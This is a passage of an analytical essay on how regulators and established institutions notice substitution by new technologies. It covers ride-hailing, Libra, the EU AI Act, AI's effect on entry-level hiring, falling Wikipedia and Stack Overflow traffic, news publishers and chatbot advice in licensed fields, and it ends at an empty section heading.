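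Recognising chatbots as a substitute for search made the judge's order stricter in one respect and more lenient in another. He extended the ban on exclusive distribution deals to Google's Gemini chatbot, so that Google could not carry its dominance into the new market. He also refused to ban Google's payments to the companies that distribute its search engine, partly because AI companies already had the money and technology to compete with Google. If chatbots turn out to depend on Google's search results, that leniency will look premature.

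### Giving the newcomer a legal category

Taxi regulators noticed ride-hailing almost at once. In October 2010, a few months after Uber opened in San Francisco as UberCab, city and state officials ordered it to stop operating as an unlicensed taxi service. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and carried on. California created a new legal category for such firms in 2013. In London, only traditional taxis may use a taximeter, so the transport authority asked the High Court whether a driver's phone running the Uber app counted as one. The court ruled in 2015 that it did not, because a remote server calculated the fare. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber provided transport rather than just an online service, which left EU countries free to regulate it. Uber lobbied heavily throughout. The delay came from arguments about how to classify Uber, not from a failure to notice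 it, since taxi drivers were blocking streets in protest.

The European Union had a similar problem with AI. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed an AI Act that set duties according to a system's intended purpose. The strictest duties applied to "high-risk" uses in eight areas, such as hiring and policing. The Commission could later add uses to the list, but only within those areas. The proposal had no category for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. The closest it came was a recital that suppliers of "pre-trained models", among others, should cooperate with the companies that used them. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a model that could write essays, answer questions and produce code, ten months before the proposal.

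| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No category |
| November 2021 | Draft by Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states | Defines it, but exempts it unless someone gives it a regulated purpose |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Would apply some high-risk duties, with details to follow |
| June 2023 | European Parliament's position | Duties for makers of "foundation models" |
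| 2024 | Final Act | Duties for makers of all general-purpose models, and more for the most powerful |

The EU was slow to regulate general-purpose AI partly because it failed to foresee ChatGPT and partly because negotiators disagreed over whom to regulate. They had defined general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT appeared, but disagreed about whether its makers or the companies that adapted it should bear the duties. ChatGPT's popularity made the question urgent and helped the side that wanted binding rules for the makers. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI start-ups, still proposed, unsuccessfully, to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct.

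### Why Libra was different

On 18 June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that people could send each other through its apps from 2020. France's finance minister objected the same day, and the G7 group of large economies set up a working party under Benoît Cœuré of the European Central Bank. On 10 July the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, told Congress that the project raised serious concerns and could not go ahead until Facebook had dealt with them. Cœuré's group gave the G7 its first report within a month of the announcement. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard withdrew in October, and in January 2022 the project sold its assets without having launched. Libra never had any share of payments, so its recognition lag is negative whatever share it is measured from.

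| Case | When officials noticed | What held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow banking | Years before the crisis | Misjudged danger, unused powers, lobbying |
| Instagram | Before the purchase | No evidence yet about switching |
| Ride-hailing | Within months | Disputed legal category, lobbying |
| General-purpose AI | Within about 17 months of GPT-3 | A law built around intended uses, then disagreement |
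| Libra | The same day | Very little |

Several things set Libra apart. Facebook called it a currency, so central bankers knew it was their business, and over two billion people already used the company's services. Money market funds, by contrast, grew over decades and were never marketed as banks. Libra also threatened governments, few politicians wanted to defend Facebook after its privacy scandals, and no voters yet depended on the product. Subprime lending had political support because it produced profits, jobs and new homeowners.

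Central banks' legal powers over Libra were unclear, since nobody had settled whether it was a deposit, a security or something else. But Libra needed partners such as Visa and PayPal that regulators already supervised. Two American senators wrote to some of those partners, warning that taking part would bring closer scrutiny of all their payment business. A chatbot that gives advice usually reserved for licensed people doesn't need a partner that regulators already supervise.

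Central banks responded quickly to Libra, Facebook's proposed digital currency, but that does not prove they judged it well. They may have reacted more to Facebook's size and name than to what the currency would do, since Tether, a digital token tied to the dollar, had circulated since 2014 and drawn much less official attention. Because Libra never launched, nobody can tell how much harm they prevented.

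### By firm or by activity

Most financial rules before 2008 applied to types of firm. A company that took deposits was a bank and had to hold capital, but a fund that took the same customer's cash did not. The common remedy is to regulate activities, so that anyone who borrows short-term and lends long-term meets similar requirements. In 2020 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national authorities, summarized this principle for currencies like Libra as "same business, same risk, same rules".

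Regulating firms still has advantages. A supervisor who licenses a whole company can ask for its books, see how its risks combine and close it down. Rules for an activity also depend on how the activity is defined, and firms can redesign a product to fall outside the definition, as in the argument over Uber and taximeters.

The AI Act is a reason not to expect too much of the activity approach. The 2021 proposal already regulated uses regardless of provider, but it did not cover general-purpose models because their makers had not chosen a use. Legislators closed that gap by adding duties for a type of product and the companies that make it.

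## Labour data on AI and entry-level hiring

New York tried to collect data on AI-related layoffs by adding a question to a form that firms already file. Its Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to notify the state before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has had a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Giella (2026) repeated that result in December in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

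The same article gives a very different count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, which was 21% of all the cuts Challenger counted and up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025.

### A silent form and a loud tally

Challenger's count covers the whole country, while New York's form covers only some employers in one state. The state's law applies to private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees there (Gutstein and Uddin, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025), and a cut of fewer than 25 people generally needs no notice. A nurses' union says that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off twelve nurses as a direct result of AI (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026),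 a cut below that threshold.

Coverage cannot explain all of the difference, though. Suppose automation had contributed to 21% of New York's notices, and only one company in ten that should have ticked the box did so. Each notice would then have a 2.1% chance of carrying a tick, and the chance of 160 blank forms in a row would be 0.979¹⁶⁰, or about 3%. So either AI plays a much smaller part in New York's mass layoffs than Challenger's figure suggests, or hardly any employer answers the question truthfully. (Challenger's 21% is a share of jobs, and a few very large companies may account for much of it, so the share of notices could well be lower.)

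Employers have reasons to leave the box blank. The state added the question to the form without changing the statute, so companies may doubt that they have to answer it. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether it has to be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, thinks that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) named employers' reluctance as an obstacle two months before the state added the box.

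Companies have the opposite incentive with investors, because cutting staff thanks to AI sounds more efficient than having hired too many people or lost customers. Oracle told its shareholders in an annual report that AI had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who posts as random walker, argues that companies are "AI-washing" layoffs of software engineers by blaming AI for cuts they made for other reasons. He counts New York's blank forms as evidence, but they are weak evidence because a company that had replaced people with AI would also have reasons not to tick the box.

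Asking firms in private gives better evidence. The New York Fed surveys businesses in New York and northern New Jersey, and its blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that very few had laid people off because of AI, though some had cut back hiring because of it. Firms risk little by admitting to layoffs in a survey, so the absence of AI layoffs from New York's layoff forms is probably partly accurate, but the forms don't record decisions not to hire.

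### Stock and flow

A stock is a total at one moment, such as the number of people an occupation employs. A flow is the movement into or out of that total over a period, such as the number of people employers hire in a year. Hiring can fall by a much larger percentage than headcount. In a hypothetical occupation of 100,000 people, 8% retire or change career each year and employers hire 8,000 replacements, so headcount stays level. If AI takes over some of the routine work and employers replace only half of the people who leave, hiring falls by 50% in the first year and headcount falls by 4%.

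| Year | Leavers | Hires | Headcount at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 96,000 |
| 2 | 7,680 | 3,840 | 92,160 |
| 3 | 7,373 | 3,686 | 88,474 |
| 4 | 7,078 | 3,539 | 84,935 |
| 5 | 6,795 | 3,397 | 81,537 |

After five years the occupation is 18% smaller, although no employer has dismissed anyone or filed a notice. A ministry that waited for headcount to fall 10% would react in the third year, although it could have seen the change in hiring in the first.

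Unemployment figures can also miss a fall in entry-level hiring. A young person who never gets a job as a paralegal does not count as an unemployed paralegal. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, a 2025 paper on American workers, found that employment among workers under 30 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 8%, with no rise in their unemployment. Because the under-30s are about a quarter of the workforce, their losses reduce the total by only about 2%, so it looks stable. Some of the missing young workers may have moved to other occupations, although according to the paper this is less likely, given how long young people's job searches have become.

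Yale University's Budget Lab tracks the whole labour market with an index of how much the mix of occupations has changed since a starting date. In October 2025 the lab found no "discernible disruption" in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release (quoted in Language Log's *AI: Not taking jobs yet?*, 2025). Martha Gimbel and her colleagues at the lab noted that computers took nearly a decade after their public release to become common in offices, and longer to change how offices worked.

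Their finding is good evidence against mass displacement by that date, but such an index barely responds to a hiring freeze. If the invented occupation is part of a workforce of two million, and the 4,000 people it no longer needs after the first year find work elsewhere, the mix of occupations shifts by only 0.2 percentage points, although hiring in the occupation has halved. The Yale researchers saw the jobs of recent graduates diverging from those of graduates aged 25 to 34, and said that either AI or a slowing job market could be the reason.

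AI can make job vacancies overstate hiring. Research cited by the Stanford economists discussed next suggests that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

### Payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied employment using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. Their main sample was full-time staff at firms with unbroken records from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, using existing ratings produced with OpenAI's GPT-4. They then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released.

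Overall employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of general job losses. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which is the study's main figure. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

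The change happened almost entirely through hiring. Since 2022, fewer workers of every age have left their jobs, and departures among young workers fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those barely exposed. Departures should have risen if employers were dismissing young staff to replace them. Base pay hardly moved, even for new recruits, so a government watching wages would have seen little of the change.

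Without adjusting for changes at each firm, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. Newspapers have reported it at 13%, 16% and 19% in successive versions of the study, which makes it look as if it has grown by half in a year. It seems to have grown faster than it did because the 13% and 16% figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for those changes, while the 19% figure did not.

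The study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. People hand some tasks over to the model entirely and use it as an assistant on others. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude's users mostly handed tasks over, by about 10% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations), and the effect shrank steadily with age. There was no such fall in occupations where people mostly used Claude as an assistant. Claude's users are not representative of the workforce, but the pattern held in three later releases of the data.

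Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at written knowledge, which is most of what new graduates bring, and worse at knowledge people pick up on the job. Employers may then want fewer beginners and the same number of experienced staff, even though experienced staff start out as beginners. When the researchers controlled for how many graduates each occupation employs, the link between written knowledge and slower hiring of young people was no longer statistically significant.

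Official statistics would have struggled to reveal this pattern, because the government's monthly household survey interviews too few people to give reliable figures for groups as narrow as 23-year-old bookkeepers. The pattern became public in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, because a private payroll company shared its records with three economists.

### The case against AI as the cause

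Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and warn that they cannot show how much of the gap AI caused. Other researchers have expressed considerably stronger doubts about AI's role.

The most obvious objection to blaming AI for the decline in entry-level hiring is timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline began before the chatbot's release, and payroll data also show an early start. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. For the youngest workers, employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30, so roughly 13 points of the fall only reversed the boom.

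Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the boom had already unwound by November 2022, so a return to normal should have stopped there. Instead the gap kept widening for more than three years and is now 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. This is a fair answer to the claim that the whole decline is an after-effect of 2020, but it is less effective against the suggestion that some other slow change was already pushing these occupations down and continued to do so.

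Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed in the version of the study with the 16% figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues associate Iscenko and Millet's work with a rival explanation, interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms often stop hiring first when borrowing becomes more expensive. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the decline for young workers in the most exposed group barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may be a poor guide to what happened in offices. The gap also kept growing after rates had levelled off and started to fall, which is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

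Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the result more, cutting the 18-point decline to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, it cuts a 19-point decline to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Graduates might be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic. Or AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The data can't separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations, so there is nothing to compare the exposed graduate jobs with.

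To my mind the sceptics' strongest evidence is the comparison with a much larger government survey, the American Community Survey.

 

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll sample and 2.2 points in the survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The payroll sample comes from ADP, whose clients are larger than average, and it overrepresents exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to a revision of the survey's population weights. The comparison ends in 2024, before the most recent widening. Even so, 19% is not a suitable estimate for the whole country.

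All of these studies rate how much AI could do in an occupation, and few observe whether employers use it. Studies that do observe use disagree. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites one study that links firms' adoption of AI to slower hiring of juniors, another from Denmark that finds no early-career decline tied to adoption, and a third in which companies that adopted GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, hired more entry-level software engineers.

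The evidence is fairly good that large American employers have hired fewer young people into AI-exposed occupations than into others. AI probably accounts for some of that, because the decline follows the way people use AI and is concentrated among the young, which interest rates alone would not predict. The 19% figure is probably too high as an estimate of AI's own effect, and the data are compatible with a much smaller effect.

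### France, Canada and freelancers

The Banque de France reports in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, while total headcount shows no discernible fall. This pattern is close to that of the invented occupation.

A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak job market for all young people could explain much of the decline. The French and Canadian results can both be right, since hiring can fall across all jobs and fall further in those exposed to AI.

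The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the early evidence mixed. It describes a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors. It also cites research finding that, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Because clients hire freelancers separately for each job, displacement should show up sooner in freelance work than in salaried work, where existing staff make a drop in hiring harder to see.

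### New reporting laws

New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many people AI had displaced, how many hours of work it had cut or added, and how many posts they had chosen not to refill because of it. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) says the labour department would publish the results by sector, region and size of business.

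Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the Act by 4 September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that legislators were urging her to hurry. Giella's December review of state laws on AI and layoffs covered New York's checkbox but not the Act.

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds to the state's layoff-notice law. Employers will have to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* points out that the thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same, so small job cuts will still go unreported. The state must also publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement and study AI's effect on hiring. Connecticut's law, in force since October 2026, also ties disclosure to layoff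 notices.

| Measure | Status | Would it register the invented occupation? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's checkbox | In use since March 2025 | No, because nobody is laid off |
| Connecticut's law | In force since October 2026 | No, for the same reason |
| California's SB 951 | Takes effect in July 2027 | Not through notices, but the study of hiring might |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed in June 2026, unsigned on 4 September | Yes, if employers attribute the empty posts to AI |

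The condition in the last row is a serious limitation. A manager who leaves a post empty may be saving money, waiting for demand to recover and counting on AI to cover the work, all at once. The Act would ask that manager to name AI as the reason, and employers in New York have already shown that they tend not to do so when they can avoid it. The Act would also miss posts that a growing company never creates, since it counts only those that the company chose not to refill.

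A second New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would require employers to notify affected employees and provide 90 days of continued work, equivalent pay or retraining. One trigger is a cut in hours equal to at least 25% of total workforce time within twelve months. The invented occupation shrinks by 4% a year, so it would never reach that threshold, and when a post is left empty there is no affected employee to notify.

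Governments could avoid the question of motive by collecting the number of people each employer hires, by age and occupation, and leaving the explanation to researchers. The data would show within a year if entry-level hiring had halved, though it would not prove that AI was responsible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have started to publish something similar, a public dashboard that updates their main results every month. It depends on one payroll company continuing to share its records, and it covers only that company's customers.

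## Usage data on reference works, news and licensed advice

Anyone can download Wikipedia's page-view data, so researchers don't have to rely on a company's willingness to share it, the way the economists who used ADP's payroll records did. For a while in 2025, though, the figures showed the wrong trend.

### Readers who were not people

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, counts page views by people separately from those by bots, which are programs that fetch pages automatically. Around May 2025 the human count rose unusually high, mostly because of visits from Brazil. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, these visitors were bots designed to look human. The Foundation revised its detection rules, recounted the affected months and found that views by people were about 8% lower than a year earlier. Marshall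 Miller announced this on 17 October 2025 in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* and attributed the decline to generative AI and social media.

Bots can inflate a website's count of human views. In a hypothetical example, a site's filter catches most bots but counts a few as people. Over a year, the site loses 8% of its human views while bots become more numerous and better disguised.

| Page views (millions) | Last year | This year |
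|---|---|---|
| By people | 100 | 92 |
| By bots | 50 | 75 |
| Share of bot views the filter misses | 4% | 16% |
| Bot views counted as human | 2 | 12 |
| Reported human views | 102 | 104 |

Reported human views rise by 2% while true human views fall by 8%. Most of the error comes from bots disguised as human readers. If the filter had still missed only 4% of bot views, the site would have reported 95 million human views, a fall of 7%, which is close to the true 8%.

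AI companies use bots to collect web pages for training their models and answering users' questions, so the technology that draws readers away from Wikipedia also sends it more bots. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Petrillo and Müller, who work for the Foundation, report that bots account for 35% of its page views and 65% of its most expensive traffic. Bots cost more to serve because they request obscure pages that the Foundation's nearby servers don't store. Its engineers therefore had a warning that bots were multiplying, but they couldn't tell from it which apparent readers were bots.

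The true fall may be larger or smaller than 8%. The Foundation's chart shows revised figures only from the spring of 2025, so the comparison is between a strict count for 2025 and a looser one for 2024. In the invented example, applying a perfect filter only to the second year would give a fall of 9.8% (from 102 to 92), which is too large. But Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, warns in *Wikipedia at 25* that detection always misses a significant share of bots, so the real audience is probably smaller than the charts show.

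The Foundation was also lucky that the bot traffic was easy to notice. Its staff looked again at the traffic because of an improbable surge from one country. They might have mistaken the same number of visits for regular readers if the visits had been spread evenly across the world and the year.

### How much of the fall is due to Google?

In May 2024, Google began showing all American users AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the ordinary links. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated the effect on Wikipedia. About 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions live mostly in Europe, where Google did not introduce the summaries by default until 2025. The researchers could therefore compare the same articles in different languages before and after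 the American launch.

They matched 499,927 articles that exist in both English and German, and counted the visits each received from search engines in an average month.

| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

The English and German editions both lost search visits, so something besides American AI Overviews, such as the time of year, also reduced them. If the English articles had lost only as much as the German ones, they would have had 3,764 visits a month. They had 5.45% fewer. The same calculation with French articles gives 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

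This method assumes that English and German readership would otherwise have moved in parallel. The estimate stays clearly below zero only if unrelated differences between the two after the launch were at most about 40% as large as the biggest one before it, which is not a wide margin. A shorter comparison with Japanese articles gave a fall of 16.5%, so the size of the estimate depends on the comparison language. But all three comparisons show a decline, and a test that treated March as the launch date found no decline.

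The estimate also covers only visits that came directly from a search engine, so it leaves out any further articles that the lost readers would have clicked through to.

A later experiment found a much larger effect on websites in general. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, describes how Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen paid 1,065 American adults to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension silently removed AI Overviews for some of them, chosen at random. On searches that would normally show an AI Overview, the summary cut clicks to other websites by 40%, from 0.62 to 0.37 per search. Links inside the summaries supplied only about 7% of the clicks on those searches.

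The two results can both be right, because most readers of English Wikipedia in 2024 never saw a summary. Estimates of how often summaries appear range from 18% of Google searches, in outside audits, to 41% in the experiment. If each summary removes 40% of clicks and only American readers, who make up 40% of the total, are affected, the expected loss to English Wikipedia is between 2.9% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.18) and 6.6% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.41), a range that includes the measured 5%.

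### Google's reply

Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that Google disputes referrals as a measure. Referrals are limited as a measure of how well users are served, because a person can learn the height of a mountain from a summary, perhaps faster than before, without visiting a site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan accept that their figures do not measure whether users are better off. Lost visits are still the right thing to count for detecting substitution.

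Google's broader defence is that websites are not losing much traffic. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote that the company still sends billions of clicks to the web every day and that the total is "relatively stable year-over-year". Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that Google gave no data, and that by August 2025 the summaries were more than a year old in the United States, so the year used for comparison already included them. A stable total could also include losses at encyclopaedias and newspapers offset by gains at shops.

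In July 2026, another Google executive, Nick Fox, said that AI features in search send websites billions of clicks a week. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, notes that outsiders cannot check this figure or the daily one. Agarwal and Sen's experiment provides independent evidence on the claim that the remaining clicks are better. Visitors stayed on websites just as long, and left just as quickly, whether or not they had seen a summary.

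### Editors and donors

Wikipedia does not sell advertising, but it recruits editors and raises money from its visitors. The Wikimedia Foundation has acknowledged that it is losing visits from Google. Its draft annual plan for 2026–27 describes these visits as "in structural decline" and says nearly 90% of visitors have historically come that way. (Industry estimates that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite put the share from all search engines at 70–80%.) In May, The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that the Foundation would count it a success if page views from Google fell by less than 10% by the end of December.

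The plan estimates that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion readers a month, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors. The donor count is from the 2023–24 financial year and the editor count is from 2024–25, so neither can show how people responded to the decline the Foundation announced in October 2025.

*Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026) reports that annual page views on the Wikimedia Foundation's sites fell from 194 billion to 177 billion between 2016 and 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83%. New registrations fell from 317,000 to 202,000 a month, but edits rose by 37%. Henner concludes that a shrinking group of volunteers is doing more of the work. The figures only partly support this, because the number of experienced editors could have held steady for years while fewer newcomers registered.

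Chatbots cannot have caused most of that decline, since it began long before them. Henner calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire" and blames a generation that scrolls through fragments instead of searching for articles. This is plausible, but it rests on broad trends and does not separate the two causes.

Wikipedia's losses are also debatable. The Foundation estimates that five billion people consume its content, many of them through search results and AI answers. Those readers still get the information, but they no longer see the donation appeal or the edit button, and editors cannot see that they are reading.

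### A website that could count its questions

Stack Overflow, where programmers ask one another for help, had to respond to chatbots much sooner. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, its moderators banned answers written with the chatbot because too many were wrong. They treated ChatGPT as a source of bad answers, but programmers could also ask it their questions instead of posting them on Stack Overflow.

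The number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell from about 109,000 in November 2022 to about 26,000 in December 2024. Questions had been declining for years, so comparing the two months exaggerates ChatGPT's effect. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Relative to these, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release.

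In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Burtch, Lee and Chen also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but none in Reddit's forums for programmers. They thought Reddit's stronger social ties protected it. They found that the losses on Stack Overflow were concentrated among newer users, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar falls among beginners and experienced members.

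Stack Overflow acknowledged the effect in an August 2023 blog post answering claims that its traffic had collapsed. It said traffic had fallen by an average of about 5% that year, and attributed a 14% drop in April mainly to developers trying OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4.

People noticed the substitution early partly because of who used the first sites affected. According to UCLA Anderson Review, those sites served students and technically skilled people, who were also the first to adopt chatbots. On other sites, adopters were too few and too scattered to show up in the usage data. Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht found that Wikipedia still appeared unaffected in 2023.

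Stack Overflow published its question count, which was much harder for AI activity to inflate than Wikipedia's readership, because a crawler that reads a page adds a page view but does not post a question. An institution that wants early warning might do well to track human activity that crawlers have no reason to imitate.

### News publishers

Publishers were wary of AI Overviews before they had a long series of usage figures. When Google launched the feature in May 2024, Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, predicted that it would be catastrophic for its members' traffic. A year later Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, said that "Google is shifting from being a search engine to an answer engine", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Thompson named both the substitute and the function, which few annual reports do.

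Published figures for lost traffic vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) cites estimates by the data firm Similarweb that visits to CNN's website fell by about 30% in a year, and visits to Business Insider and HuffPost by around 40%. These estimates count visits from every source, so they also reflect the drop in news readership after an election year. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but two of those three years came before AI Overviews.

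DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is the worst case rather than the average, and the company wants the regulator to act.

Independent data show a less dramatic shift in the same direction. In 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of American adults and found that they clicked an ordinary link on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits. PPC Land reports that Google challenged the method. It does have a weakness, because the questions that trigger a summary may be ones that people would have settled without clicking anyway. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem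 by using random assignment, and their result is close to Pew's.

Publishers can also misjudge AI's effect on their traffic by counting only the visits it sends them. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) separates these visits from those lost because people use ordinary search less. A website can receive a relatively large share of AI visits and still have fewer visitors than before.

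Publishers knew about the threat, but none testified in the Google search case. In his remedies decision in September 2025, Judge Mehta declined to give them a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products, writing that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch, who directs a centre at the Open Markets Institute, a group critical of large technology companies, argues that the experiment now provides that evidence. It came too late for that case, but competition authorities in the European Union, Britain, Brazil and India are still examining Google's AI search.

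| Incumbent | Public acknowledgement | Main evidence at the time | Months since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | August 2023 | Its own traffic | 8 |
| News publishers | May 2024 | A forecast, on the launch of AI Overviews | 17 |
| Wikimedia Foundation | October 2025 | Page views after the recount | 34 |

These are not strictly recognition lags, because nobody knows when AI reached a given share of each function. They also overstate the delay for publishers and Wikipedia, since AI Overviews did not exist until May 2024. The Foundation's staff knew about chatbots by 2023, when they built a Wikipedia plug-in for ChatGPT. They saw the possible substitute about two years before their figures showed how many readers had gone.

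### Advice without a licence

Newspapers notice when fewer people visit, but a doctor or lawyer has no record of people who asked a chatbot when they might otherwise have made an appointment.

Most countries restrict the practice of medicine and law to licensed people, and many do the same for psychotherapy. Anyone has long been allowed to publish general information, such as a medical encyclopaedia or a guide to writing a will, but licensing applies to advice on a particular person's case. A general chatbot can easily end up giving such advice, because users describe their symptoms or eviction notice and get an answer about them. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy has forbidden tailored advice that requires a licence unless a professional is involved, but users still ask for it.

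OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. The company's count includes harmless queries such as how much protein an egg contains. A Pew survey published in February 2026 found that 12% of American teenagers had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice. When Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed people aged 12 to 21 a year earlier, about 13% had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. The share was 22% among those aged 18 and over, and nearly all users found the advice helpful.

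American states began to respond in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

| State | Law passed | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | March 2025 | Makes mental-health chatbots disclose that they are AI, and limits advertising and the sale of users' data |
| Nevada | June 2025 | Bans companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Bans therapy by AI, and lets licensed therapists use it for administrative help |
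| California | October 2025 | Bans AI products from implying that they hold a health-care licence |

The Nevada and California laws apply based on what a company claims about its product, and Utah's applies based largely on whether the chatbot appears to offer therapy. Illinois's law goes further, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but it exempts self-help material that does not purport to be therapy. The maker of a general chatbot presented as an assistant therefore has a good argument that none of the four laws covers it, even if it discusses a user's panic attacks every night. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had much the same gap, because it classified systems by their intended purpose.

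Legal advice follows the same pattern. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had sold its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its product matched a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Because the offence was in the advertising, a chatbot that gave the same help with a parking fine but was not advertised this way would not have committed it.

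### Replacement or a first appointment?

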